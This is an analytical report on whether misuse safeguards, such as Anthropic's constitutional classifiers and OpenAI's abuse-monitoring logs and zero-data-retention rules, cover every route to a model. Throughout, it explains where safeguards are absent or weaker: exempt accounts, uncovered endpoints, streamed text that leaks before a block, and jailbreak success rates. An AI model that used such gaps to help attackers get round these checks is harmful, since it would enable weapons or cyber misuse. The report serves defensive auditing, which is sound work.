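# Measuring whether AI misuse safeguards cover every route to a model

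## What safeguard coverage means and where it can fail

Safeguard coverage is the share of requests to an AI model on which a given protection against misuse runs and can have some effect. Misuse means using a model for harmful ends, such as breaking into computer networks or working towards a biological weapon. Developers like Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, train their models to refuse such requests and put separate systems around them to catch what the training misses. Coverage concerns these separate systems, because refusal training is part of the model itself, while someone has to install a screening system and leave it switched on in each place where customers can reach the model.

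An access route is one distinct way for a request to reach a model, defined by the product, the endpoint (the address that the software calls), the contract terms and the company hosting the model. A model usually has many routes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is available through ChatGPT, OpenAI's own API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests), Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Two customers who call the same endpoint are on different routes if only one of them lets the provider keep its conversations.

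### From the user to the model and back

When a person types a question into an app, the app sends the text to the provider with a key that identifies the paying account. A server checks the key, passes the text to the model, and streams the answer back as the model produces it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some safeguards act during the few seconds this takes, and the rest act later on whatever data the provider has kept.

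The real-time classifier is the first safeguard to act. It is a model that scores a prompt or answer while the server is handling it and can block it. Anthropic's version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, scores the prompt alone, then scores the growing answer in batches of tokens, each time together with the prompt. The prompt is included because attackers had found that they could tell a model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents food flavorings, so that the answer alone looked harmless. A cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier, which saves money. In the final design, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, a simple calculation on internal numbers the model already computes as it writes.

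These safeguards need readable text, the ability to cut an answer short and, for the probe, access to the model's internal state as it runs. They don't need stored history or the user's identity, so they still work under a contract that forbids storage. A different host can be a bigger problem, because the probe has to run alongside the model, and a company that serves the model on its own machines has to build that in.

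Blocking is the bluntest response. Anthropic also describes steering in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system adds instructions to the model's prompt to change the answer. The post also gives a small example of a coverage limit. Anthropic says it compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse images "on our first-party products", but doesn't say there that it does this for Claude on other companies' platforms.

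After-the-fact monitoring is automated or human review of stored prompts and answers once a request is over. The provider keeps them in an abuse-monitoring log together with classifier results. Because nobody is waiting for a reply, the provider can use a slower and stronger check. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives this as the reason monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones.

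A newer method has features of both. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. The system appends a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused, along with a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. Because these figures are based on comparison with another classifier, they don't count misuse that both missed. The assessment happens while the conversation is still in the server's working memory, so scoring needs no archive, but a reviewer would need one to check the score afterwards.

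Some misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. A request to scan a network for open ports could come from a security engineer doing routine work or from an attacker preparing a break-in. Zhang and colleagues cite a campaign Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used the company's coding tool against roughly thirty organizations. Cross-request detection looks for such misuse by examining many requests, sessions or accounts together. One of Anthropic's methods summarizes individual interactions, then analyzes the summaries for signs of misuse across an account.

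Linking one person's requests over time takes stored history, or at least stored summaries, and an identity that stays the same from one request to the next. If someone spreads a project over ten accounts, the requests appear to come from ten unrelated people. Requests made through a company's app are also hard to tell apart by user, because thousands of people share the company's key. Even with stored history and a stable identity, the safeguard may at first cover only some routes. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic plans a fully automated system for investigating attacks by January 2027, and its initial efforts will focus on potential cyberattacks "on a subset of product surfaces".

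Human review and account enforcement come last. A reviewer needs content to read and permission to read it. Enforcement (a warning, a suspension, or a ban) requires an account that the offender cannot easily replace and authority over that account. If a cloud reseller, a company offering another developer's model on its own platform, holds the customer relationship, the developer may have to ask the reseller to act. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company also gives accounts it assesses as higher risk a version of Astra's behavior that refuses a broader range of cyber requests. That assessment has to be attached to a usable identity.

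Zero data retention (ZDR) is the contract term that most limits these later stages. It requires the provider not to keep prompts or answers after processing, with stated exceptions. Banks, hospitals and law firms have obvious reasons to want such terms. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the exception is for images that its systems flag as potential child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI retains for manual review and reporting. The automated checks that OpenAI already ran under ZDR judged each interaction individually, and its staff could not review the content. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that harmful intentions may become clear only when someone views several interactions together, and that bad actors may coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

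The table shows what different features of a route can take away.

| Feature of the route | What may be missing | Safeguards that suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Stored content, and staff access to it | Cross-request detection, human review, monitoring that works from the log |
| A cloud reseller hosts the model and holds the accounts | Content, customer identity, authority to suspend, access to the running model | Potentially all of them, depending on what the two companies have agreed and built |
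| One key serves many end users | The identity of the individual | Cross-request detection, account enforcement |
| An exemption, meaning a deliberate decision to switch a safeguard off for a customer, team or platform | The safeguard itself | Usually the real-time classifier, plus any later step that relies on its flags |

### Counting it

For one safeguard on one route, over some period:

coverage = covered requests ÷ all requests

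A request is covered if the safeguard ran on it and its result reached someone who could act on it. When a real-time classifier can stop the answer automatically, the block counts as the action.

Coverage must be measured separately for each route and each safeguard, because an average can hide an unprotected route. Suppose a provider handles 99 million requests a month through its app, all checked by a classifier, and one million through an old endpoint that nobody connected to the classifier. Overall coverage is 99%, but coverage on the old endpoint is zero, so a person with access to it can avoid the classifier on every request.

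The total number of requests, which is the denominator, also has to come from a source other than the classifier's own records, such as billing. If the provider uses the classifier's records, traffic that never reached the classifier is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and measured coverage is 100%.

Three separate questions hide inside a statement like "our safeguards apply everywhere", and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

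A safeguard may be left off some routes to a model by design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions outside organizations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. A careful claim about coverage also names the traffic it applies to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company has added monitoring for misaligned behavior to "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment. Misaligned behavior here means the model itself acting against its instructions, which is a different problem from misuse. The claim clearly defines the traffic covered, which excludes requests in which the model uses no tools.

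Coverage doesn't measure whether a safeguard works as well on one route as on another. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers, people paid to break the defenses, attack two generations of Anthropic's classifier. They found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries against the older one and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one, which is a little under half the rate. Two attacks are too few to estimate the ratio reliably, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models. Still, a provider that ran the older generation on one route and the newer on another could truthfully report full coverage on both.

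**Does the result reach someone who can act?** A classifier achieves nothing if it writes its alerts to a file nobody opens. Under ZDR, OpenAI receives a signal identifying the type of activity and can take action against an account, but its reviewers cannot read the exchange to check whether the signal was right. An alert can also have different consequences on different routes by design. If Astra's misalignment monitor pauses a task, users in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the action and continue, while in the API the task stops.

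### The argument that an open route breaks

Developers now release models that they believe would be dangerous without safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it because the company concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on those safeguards being in place everywhere the company believes they are.

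Engineers in other fields set out this sort of reasoning in a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a UK defense standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The environment matters here because adding or removing a classifier changes it.

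Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out such a case for a hypothetical developer selling an AI assistant through an API. The UK government's AI Security Institute, some of whose staff were co-authors, presents the work as an attempt to say which measurements of a safeguard should decide whether a model goes on sale. In shortened form, and with the original numbering, the case runs:

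- The assistant does not add risk of a certain class above a threshold T (C0).
- The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one known pathway to large-scale harm (C1).
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own policies, help along that pathway keeps risk below T (C2). This rests on tests that err on the pessimistic side (C2.2) and on a promise to correct the deployment within one month of identifying a problem (C2.1).
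- The safeguards will in fact stay in place and remain effective (C3).

The tests work like this. Experts write a set of harmful requests that stands for what a novice would need to ask. A red team tries to get them answered despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many hours each member spends and how many requests succeed. It measures the delay from account bans separately and adds it. An "uplift model" then turns the hours into an estimate of harm:

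risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* is the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the probability that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The developer computes this for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the added risk in C0.

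Safeguards affect *p(t)* by slowing the attacker's work. If an attacker needs answers to *r* requests and would get through *Q* a day on an unprotected model, the work takes *r/Q* days. With safeguards it takes *r/Q + E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the time lost to evading them. In this analysis, the whole benefit of safeguards comes from *E(r)*. For example, an attacker who needs 60 answers and gets two a day would finish in 30 days without safeguards. If evasion takes another 60 days, the same progress takes 90, and many people will have given up by then.

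Clymer and colleagues treat the deployment as one thing with one set of safeguards, but real deployments have several routes, and an attacker can choose among them. A natural extension gives each route *k* its own evasion time *E_k(r)* and an entry time *A_k*, the time it takes to get access to that route. The attacker's overall delay, *E(r)*, is then the smallest value of *A_k + E_k(r)* across all the routes. Improving the best-defended route does not change this minimum. If one route is quick to join and has no classifiers, *E(r)* falls to about the time it takes to get past the model's own refusals.

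Refusals provide some protection. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can retry after a refusal, and if the safety case relied on classifiers, that protection is now missing.

An open route makes several of the case's steps fail, for different reasons. Sub-claim C2.2.1.3 is that the safeguards in the test are a conservative stand-in for those in deployment, which is false on the open route. C2.2.1.4 relies on the red team having at least the access that novices have. A red team that received credentials only for the guarded API did not have that access, so its hours measure the effort needed to misuse the model through the API rather than through the open route. C3 fails most plainly, because it requires the safeguards to stay in place and the open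 route never had them. Part of the evidence for C3 is that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, but this leaves out the developer's own misconfigured servers and forgotten endpoints. C2 may still hold, since it begins with "if the safeguards stay in place", but it no longer supports C0 on its own.

The promise to respond within one month does not make the argument sound either. Using example parameters, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak, one that works on practically any question, suddenly defeating the safeguards. Risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month to respond was enough. But the month begins only when the developer identifies the problem, and a route without monitoring produces few signs of one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports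 that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, and that flagged traffic there went unrecorded.

An attacker who finds an open route avoids the work of getting past a safeguard. Anthropic's 2025 report gives figures for that work from a public challenge against an early classifier. In the challenge, 339 people got past the classifier on the first of eight chemical-weapons questions, but only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Those figures are for people working in early 2025, and attack tools have since improved. By October 2026, Anthropic had an automated red-teaming system that took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat the best human submissions against three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers.

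Disguising requests to evade classifiers also tends to make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguise techniques to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker using a route without classifiers doesn't need the disguise, so they avoid this loss.

Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in a footnote to its 2025 report. It would treat any period when its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions as somewhat like a period with universal jailbreaks available, "although worse". The report estimated that highly effective public jailbreaks would exist on at most one day in every five to ten, whereas a publicly accessible route with no classifier has the equivalent of a classifier outage every day.

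The best argument for leaving a route uncovered is that attackers would find it hard to get access. They have to know that the route exists and then get onto it, and the novices in the safety case have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. If the route requires a signed enterprise contract and a check on the customer, *A_k* may exceed the time needed to beat the classifiers on other routes, and the gap does little harm. This argument is reasonable, and Anthropic uses roughly the same one to justify switching classifiers off for customers it has vetted. But the developer then has to measure the barrier to access, as it would measure a classifier, and consider the ways around it. An attacker with a stolen key, for example, bypasses the vetting of the customer it belongs to, and Anthropic pays threat-intelligence firms to watch for markets in leaked keys from exempt organizations.

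## Anthropic's 2025 biological-weapons safeguards and their exemptions

Anthropic's exemptions date from May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a new set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The levels come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it applied the protections as a precaution. It had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. In a second report that month, the safeguards report, Anthropic argued that the protections were good enough.

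Anthropic deliberately made coverage partial from the start. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation as Opus 4, kept the weaker ASL-2 protections, which rely mainly on refusal training. Anthropic's public announcement described protections for Opus 4 against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a footnote in the activation report limits the classifiers at launch to biological weapons and mentions a possible expansion. In May 2025, questions to Opus 4 about nerve agents would have met the model's own refusals but no classifier built for the subject. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, also from Anthropic, describes filters for all four kinds of weapon on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model.

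Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The ASL-3 measures therefore don't aim to stop every leak of a single fact, and the company worried most about universal jailbreaks. The assumption also makes coverage more important, because an attacker can get all of those answers through one unguarded route.

### How the classifiers work and how Anthropic tested them

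Sharma, Tong and colleagues had published the method in January 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmless content to permit, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and harmful content to forbid, such as methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without refusal training then generates questions and answers for each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks to produce more, then train smaller or equal-sized language models to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. To respond to a new threat, they can rewrite the list and regenerate the data.

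The 2025 system had two classifiers. An input classifier scored the prompt, and an output classifier scored the answer again after every token. The output score estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁ … tₖ)

where t₁ … tₖ are the tokens written so far and y = 1 means that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the server stops the answer. A server that has cut an answer off cannot take the decision back, so during training the researchers gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score up to that point.

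For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and they estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions about weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's consumer app, which was too much for a product on sale.

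The researchers then built a version that needed less computation, trained it on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The human attackers had not targeted this version. It blocked over 95% of the automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%.

To show what these results might mean for a weapons project, Sharma and colleagues imagined one with *N* steps that must all succeed. They assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker gets a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Taking their most successful attacker as a guide, they gave an attacker facing the classifiers a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half. The chance of success per step is then

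0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, an attacker using an unguarded model succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With the classifiers in place, the probability falls to 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. The researchers call this calculation illustrative. It treats the steps as independent, although a real attacker could go back and ask again, but it shows how small reductions in the chance of success at each step compound.

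Anthropic acknowledged in the safeguards report that its production classifiers might be easier to beat than the research versions people had attacked in its large public challenge, because they were smaller and tuned for fewer false alarms. It therefore tested the release candidate separately. Staff applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions to make 10,000 prompts, and the system blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of cases. It also blocked 98.3% of successful attacks saved from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

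The report also gives results for "coverage", meaning the range of harmful topics the classifiers recognize, not the number of routes they ran on. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, 72.3% of a public set about virology and 100% of the material from an internal trial on planning an attack. Anthropic didn't expect to reach 100% on the public sets, because they exclude the most dangerous questions.

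The safeguards described above are no longer current. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores with nearly equal weights. Attackers found one high-risk attack in roughly 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. An attack counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic and used 3.5% as much computing as the older classifiers.

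One successful attack is too few to estimate a precise rate, and the attackers in the bounty program were not the best available. Expert attackers outside the program had found universal jailbreaks for the preceding version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Complete answers, streams and batches

Whether a classifier can block an answer before the user sees any of it depends on how the route delivers the answer. If the user's software waits for the complete answer, the server can hold the text until the classifier has scored all of it, and a blocked user gets nothing. Chat apps usually stream text as the model generates it, so the user may see the opening sentences before a block. In a batch job, a customer submits many requests at once and collects the results later. The provider can score every answer in full before releasing it, but has to store the results in the meantime.

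Sharma and colleagues measured how often streaming lets harmful content reach a user before the system blocks the answer. They ran their lower-compute system on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts with complete answers, and it blocked 96.7%. They then took the answers that only the output classifier had caught and cut each one at the token where its score first crossed the threshold, which left the text a user watching the stream would have received. In 117 cases, that text already contained enough to count as harmful. The block therefore came too late in 1.17% of attempts, on top of the 3.3% that the system did not block at all. A test on complete answers would count those 117 as successful blocks, so a provider can't apply a result from a batch endpoint to a streaming one without adjusting it.

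Scoring tokens in batches adds some delay. The probe's running average keeps one odd token from cutting off a harmless answer, but it also adds delay because a harmful passage has to continue for a few tokens before the average rises. An engineer can hide this delay from the user by holding back the newest tokens until they are scored, though the response then streams slightly later.

Ordinary software faults can do more damage. During the prototype test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Investigation showed that the classifier had flagged the harmful answers correctly, but the server kept sending up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after each flag. Checking only that the classifier was running would not have revealed the fault. Cunningham and colleagues later listed this sort of bug among the lessons of deployment and concluded that a provider needs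 to test the system end to end in each environment where it runs.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, part of its current developer documentation, shows how such a test can go wrong. When a classifier stops an answer, the customer's software receives a normal, successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason. A refused request in a batch job is also marked as succeeded. A tester who sent harmless probes through a batch endpoint and counted errors would find none and might conclude that the classifier was off. The tester also has to separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals, which arrive as ordinary text, because a model that declines every probe will make a missing classifier appear to work.

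If a block comes partway through a stream, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it. That is sensible advice for an honest developer, but an attacker will keep the text. Anthropic charges for the text already streamed but charges nothing if the refusal comes before any output, although the tokens still appear in the usage figures. A provider that uses billing to count all the requests on a route therefore has to count usage rather than charges, because charges leave out requests that the classifier blocked before any output.

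### Who can have the classifiers switched off

Classifiers strict enough to stop a would-be attacker will sometimes block a vaccine researcher, because the two may ask some of the same questions. To address this, Anthropic offered exemptions in May 2025 to organizations with which it had an established relationship. According to the activation report, staff first checked manually that these organizations were legitimate, had basic security measures and had followed Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic promised to keep monitoring these customers and reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on.

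Neither report specifies how many users were exempt or what an exemption turned off. The activation report refers to exemptions from "certain classifier actions", which could mean that the classifier still scores each exchange but no longer blocks any. In the safeguards report, Anthropic describes users whose output the classifiers don't restrict, which fits that reading but doesn't settle it. The difference matters for monitoring because the classifier leaves a record for reviewers only if it keeps scoring.

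Numbers came nine months later, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February.

| Exempt group | Size | Main barrier to entry |
|---|---|---|
| A major life sciences company | Up to 10,000 exemptions | Anthropic's review of the company and, since November 2025, of each person's need |
| Users of Claude Gov, a version for US national security work | No fixed limit | A Secret or Top Secret clearance and access to isolated government networks |
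| All others | A few hundred users | Anthropic's manual vetting |

The entry for individual need reflects a change made on November 19, 2025. Until then, an exemption for a large organization covered the whole organization, which could include people whose jobs had nothing to do with biology. After the change, Anthropic still reviewed the organization's security as a whole but gave access only to employees who could show they needed it. That month it also began asking whether an applicant's activities or planned use of Claude could substantially raise the risk of harm. Anthropic removed some details of the vetting from the public version, citing public safety.

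Claude Gov is the hardest case to judge. Anthropic was willing to serve the model without classifiers to as many authorized users as it had capacity for, and noted that millions of people hold the relevant clearances. It also said it did not monitor how people used the product. The Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 called for alternative controls giving "equivalent levels of assurance" whenever trusted users got reduced safeguards. Its examples included vetting, access controls, monitoring and logging. For Claude Gov, the public justification relied on the government's vetting and closed networks.

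Those are strong barriers against the novice in Anthropic's threat model, who is unlikely to get a clearance and then work from an accredited site. They protect less against a cleared insider with some expertise. The 10,000 exemptions at the life sciences company raise a more ordinary concern, because they increase the number of credentials that someone might steal. Anthropic considered abuse of exemptions unlikely, "though not implausible", and expected to grant more exemptions.

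In 2025 Anthropic called offline monitoring, its term for after-the-fact monitoring, an important backstop to the real-time classifiers. By February 2026 it had de-emphasized this monitoring because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. Yet its argument that exemptions were safe still relied on "ongoing monitoring of usage by trusted customers". Both statements could be true, since Anthropic could monitor a few hundred accounts without monitoring all its traffic, but readers had no figures to check whether they were.

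### What supported the claim that every platform was covered

The Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard on a partner's platform, where the safeguards might differ. The activation report covers this in a few lines of a table. According to the table, real-time classifiers are "consistent across environments", as are the access controls. Offline monitoring and rapid responses to jailbreaks operate in all environments "with some technical implementation differences".

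Neither report names the environments, lists the products that the classifiers protected, or explains the technical differences. Anthropic writes in the safeguards report that it has documented its evidence on partner platforms internally and will not share it, for confidentiality reasons. The public evidence that the classifiers ran on every platform was therefore Anthropic's statement that they did.

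To keep the claim true, Anthropic said it would inventory its models across "surfaces", its word for the products and platforms where people use them, and test whether the safeguards performed consistently. Before a launch on a new surface, its Responsible Scaling Officer would consider whether the safeguards still held up. If a change seriously weakened the case for them, the officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. These procedures are sensible, and someone would need the inventory and the tests to find an open route, but the reports gave no results from any of the procedures.

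The extensive attack tests don't show whether a classifier runs on every platform. People in the bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, work through a special model name that Anthropic sets up for them, so their results don't cover other platforms. Sharma and colleagues also cautioned that they had tested a chatbot with preset questions and that classifiers might perform differently in other settings.

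By February 2026 Anthropic had described a more concrete check, an automated system that regularly sends identical test prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to confirm that all three block the same content. This is a good design because it tests what each platform does with a request, so it could catch a classifier that an engineer had configured correctly but failed to connect. It could also reveal an outdated classifier on one platform, if the test included prompts that the old and new versions classify differently.

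But the Risk Report lists four places where customers could use the main commercial models: Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft Azure and Anthropic's direct service. The description of the tests leaves out Azure. Anthropic may have tested Azure in some other way, but the report contains no evidence that it did.

Anthropic's "direct service" also covers many routes, including consumer apps, streaming and batch endpoints, and accounts with different contract terms. A successful test on one route is weak evidence about the others unless all requests pass through the same software, and the report does not establish that they do. Anthropic also gave no count of prompts, schedule or record of mismatches. In an appendix on a different risk, it acknowledged that its automatic monitoring for misuse such as bioweapons development ran "heavily but not universally" on internal traffic.

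Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because partners may insist on confidentiality and naming a platform with weaker protection would direct attackers to it. Neither reason explains the absence of results from platforms that passed. A statement that Anthropic had sent a certain number of prompts to each platform in January and found no differences would have given attackers little help and shown readers which platforms were missing.

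Comparison tests also depend on the list of places to send the prompts. The inventory doesn't name the platforms on which contractors rate Claude's answers. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that the classifiers on those platforms had been off since May 2025.

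## OpenAI's monitoring and retention rules, endpoint by endpoint

Anthropic has not published its inventory of routes, but OpenAI publishes a table that could serve as part of one. The table, in OpenAI's developer documentation on data controls, lists 28 API endpoints, with how long OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for each, what else it stores, and whether the endpoint qualifies for zero data retention. This is close to a coverage register, a table with one row per access route, one column per safeguard, and evidence for each cell. But OpenAI wrote it to tell customers where their data goes, so it has no column for classifiers.

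### What OpenAI stores under each setting

OpenAI stores API customers' text for two reasons. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its rules. By default these logs last up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. It also keeps "application state", which is data that must be stored for a feature to work, such as a file that a customer uploads today and uses next week.

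Some of the misuse that developers worry about would take much longer than the thirty days that logs are kept. If someone working on a weapon needs dozens of answers over several months, the log will never contain all of them at once. An early flag could still lead OpenAI to keep the material longer or restrict the account.

OpenAI offers approved customers two settings that keep their content out of its logs. Modified abuse monitoring removes prompts and answers from the logs on every endpoint, apart from some images and files in rare cases. Zero data retention (ZDR) does the same and also stops certain features from storing content. For example, if a customer's software asks OpenAI to store a response, OpenAI ignores the instruction. Modified abuse monitoring is milder for the customer, because every feature that needs storage still works, but both settings make it about equally hard to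 detect misuse from the logs.

Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may make a model ineligible for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must first notify the customer in writing. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read that content. Retention of all other content stays the same.

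This brings back human review, but only of requests that a classifier has flagged. It would help staff check whether a flag was right, but would do much less against an attacker who splits a project into requests that each look innocent, because OpenAI would not have kept the unflagged ones. The notice could also alert a dishonest customer, though an offender who is one of the customer's many users might never hear of it. OpenAI lists only three endpoints as eligible for Safety Retention. Customers can also combine ZDR with Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff.

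Customers can apply these settings to a whole organization or to a single project, and can switch them off for one project while keeping them for the rest of the organization. Calls to the same endpoint with two of a company's keys can therefore leave different records, so a test with one key covers only that key's project.

### Eight endpoints compared

The table below gives OpenAI's default rules for eight endpoints. The last column shows whether each endpoint qualifies for ZDR.

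| Endpoint | What it does | Abuse-monitoring log | Application state | ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Answers prompts, with tools and stored context if wanted | 30 days | At least 30 days by default | Yes, with limits |
| Chat completions | Answers prompts through an older interface | 30 days | None, with exceptions | Yes, with limits |
| Batches | Processes many requests together | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
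| Files | Stores uploads for other features | 30 days | Until deleted, or until an expiry date the customer sets | No |
| Fine-tuning | Trains a model further on the customer's examples | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Agents | Runs longer tasks with several steps | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Transcriptions | Turns speech into text | None | None | Yes |
| Moderations | Scores text or images for harmful content | None | None | Yes |

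Fifteen of the 28 endpoints do not qualify for ZDR. Batches are probably the most important of these for misuse, because GPT-6 Astra is available through them and one job can contain a great many requests. OpenAI has to store a batch's answers until the customer collects them, so it can't promise zero retention.

Batches are not always open to monitoring, because customers with ZDR can still submit them. OpenAI warns that endpoints marked "No" may keep storing application state for these customers, whose content is excluded from abuse-monitoring logs on all endpoints. The prompts and answers can then stay on OpenAI's servers until somebody deletes them, without appearing in those logs. OpenAI doesn't explain whether its safety systems may search application state. If they may not, the stored batch is of no use for detecting misuse.

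OpenAI states that it generates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use by default, but its table lists "None" for transcriptions, audio translations and moderations. A register based on the general statement would be wrong for those three endpoints. These gaps look fairly harmless because a transcription model mostly writes down what someone has already said, and the moderation endpoint is a classifier that customers use to screen their own traffic.

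In the responses row, OpenAI's table lists application state as "None, see below for exceptions", but a note further down gives the default as 30 days. Even ZDR has some technical exceptions. If a customer runs a long request in the background, OpenAI stores the result for roughly ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it. To avoid repeating work, OpenAI may also cache, for up to 24 hours, encrypted numbers that the model computed from a prompt. Neither the stored results nor the cached numbers would be practical for a reviewer to read.

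Fine-tuning raises a different problem because it produces a new model. A classifier that reads the model's internal activity might work less well after further training. This matters less for now because the models OpenAI lists for fine-tuning with regional storage are older (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions).

### Storage regions and flagged images

Customers can also reduce monitoring through their choice of storage region. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions. The United States has no conditions, but for the other nine a customer must be approved for special retention controls and sign a contract amendment. In eight of those nine, customers can qualify through either modified abuse monitoring or ZDR. In Europe, the ninth, they can also qualify through Safety Retention or a form of Private Safety Processing.

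Suppose a hospital in Osaka chooses Japanese storage to satisfy a privacy rule. OpenAI then leaves the hospital's prompts and answers out of its abuse-monitoring log, even if the hospital has no objection to OpenAI keeping them for 30 days. The same applies to GPT-6 Astra, which is eligible for regional storage and which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI has to approve the customer first, which gives some protection, and its real-time checks don't need a log, but it can't go back later and read what happened.

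Storage and processing can also be in different places. OpenAI runs models inside the customer's chosen region only if that region is the United States, Europe or, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. Customers whose projects have no fixed region can send individual requests to American or European servers by changing the web address their software calls, subject to the usual retention requirements. A register therefore needs to record the address as well as the endpoint, because a classifier that works on one set of servers may be missing or out of date on another.

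The exception for images that OpenAI flags as possible child sexual abuse material applies under both modified abuse monitoring and ZDR. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them, and says the exception exists because the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

The exception also shows that, under ZDR, OpenAI can run a classifier on a customer's content, keep what the classifier flags and discard the rest. OpenAI could technically do the same with a flagged request about a pathogen, but its promise to the customer normally prevents this. Under Safety Retention, it does something similar.

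### Which checks run on API traffic

An endpoint's retention rule is little evidence of whether OpenAI runs a classifier on it. The transcriptions endpoint could have a real-time classifier even though it keeps no log, because a server can score a prompt before discarding it. OpenAI could also store prompts from another endpoint for 30 days without ever scoring them. To find out where classifiers run, we have to look at OpenAI's system cards and safety documentation.

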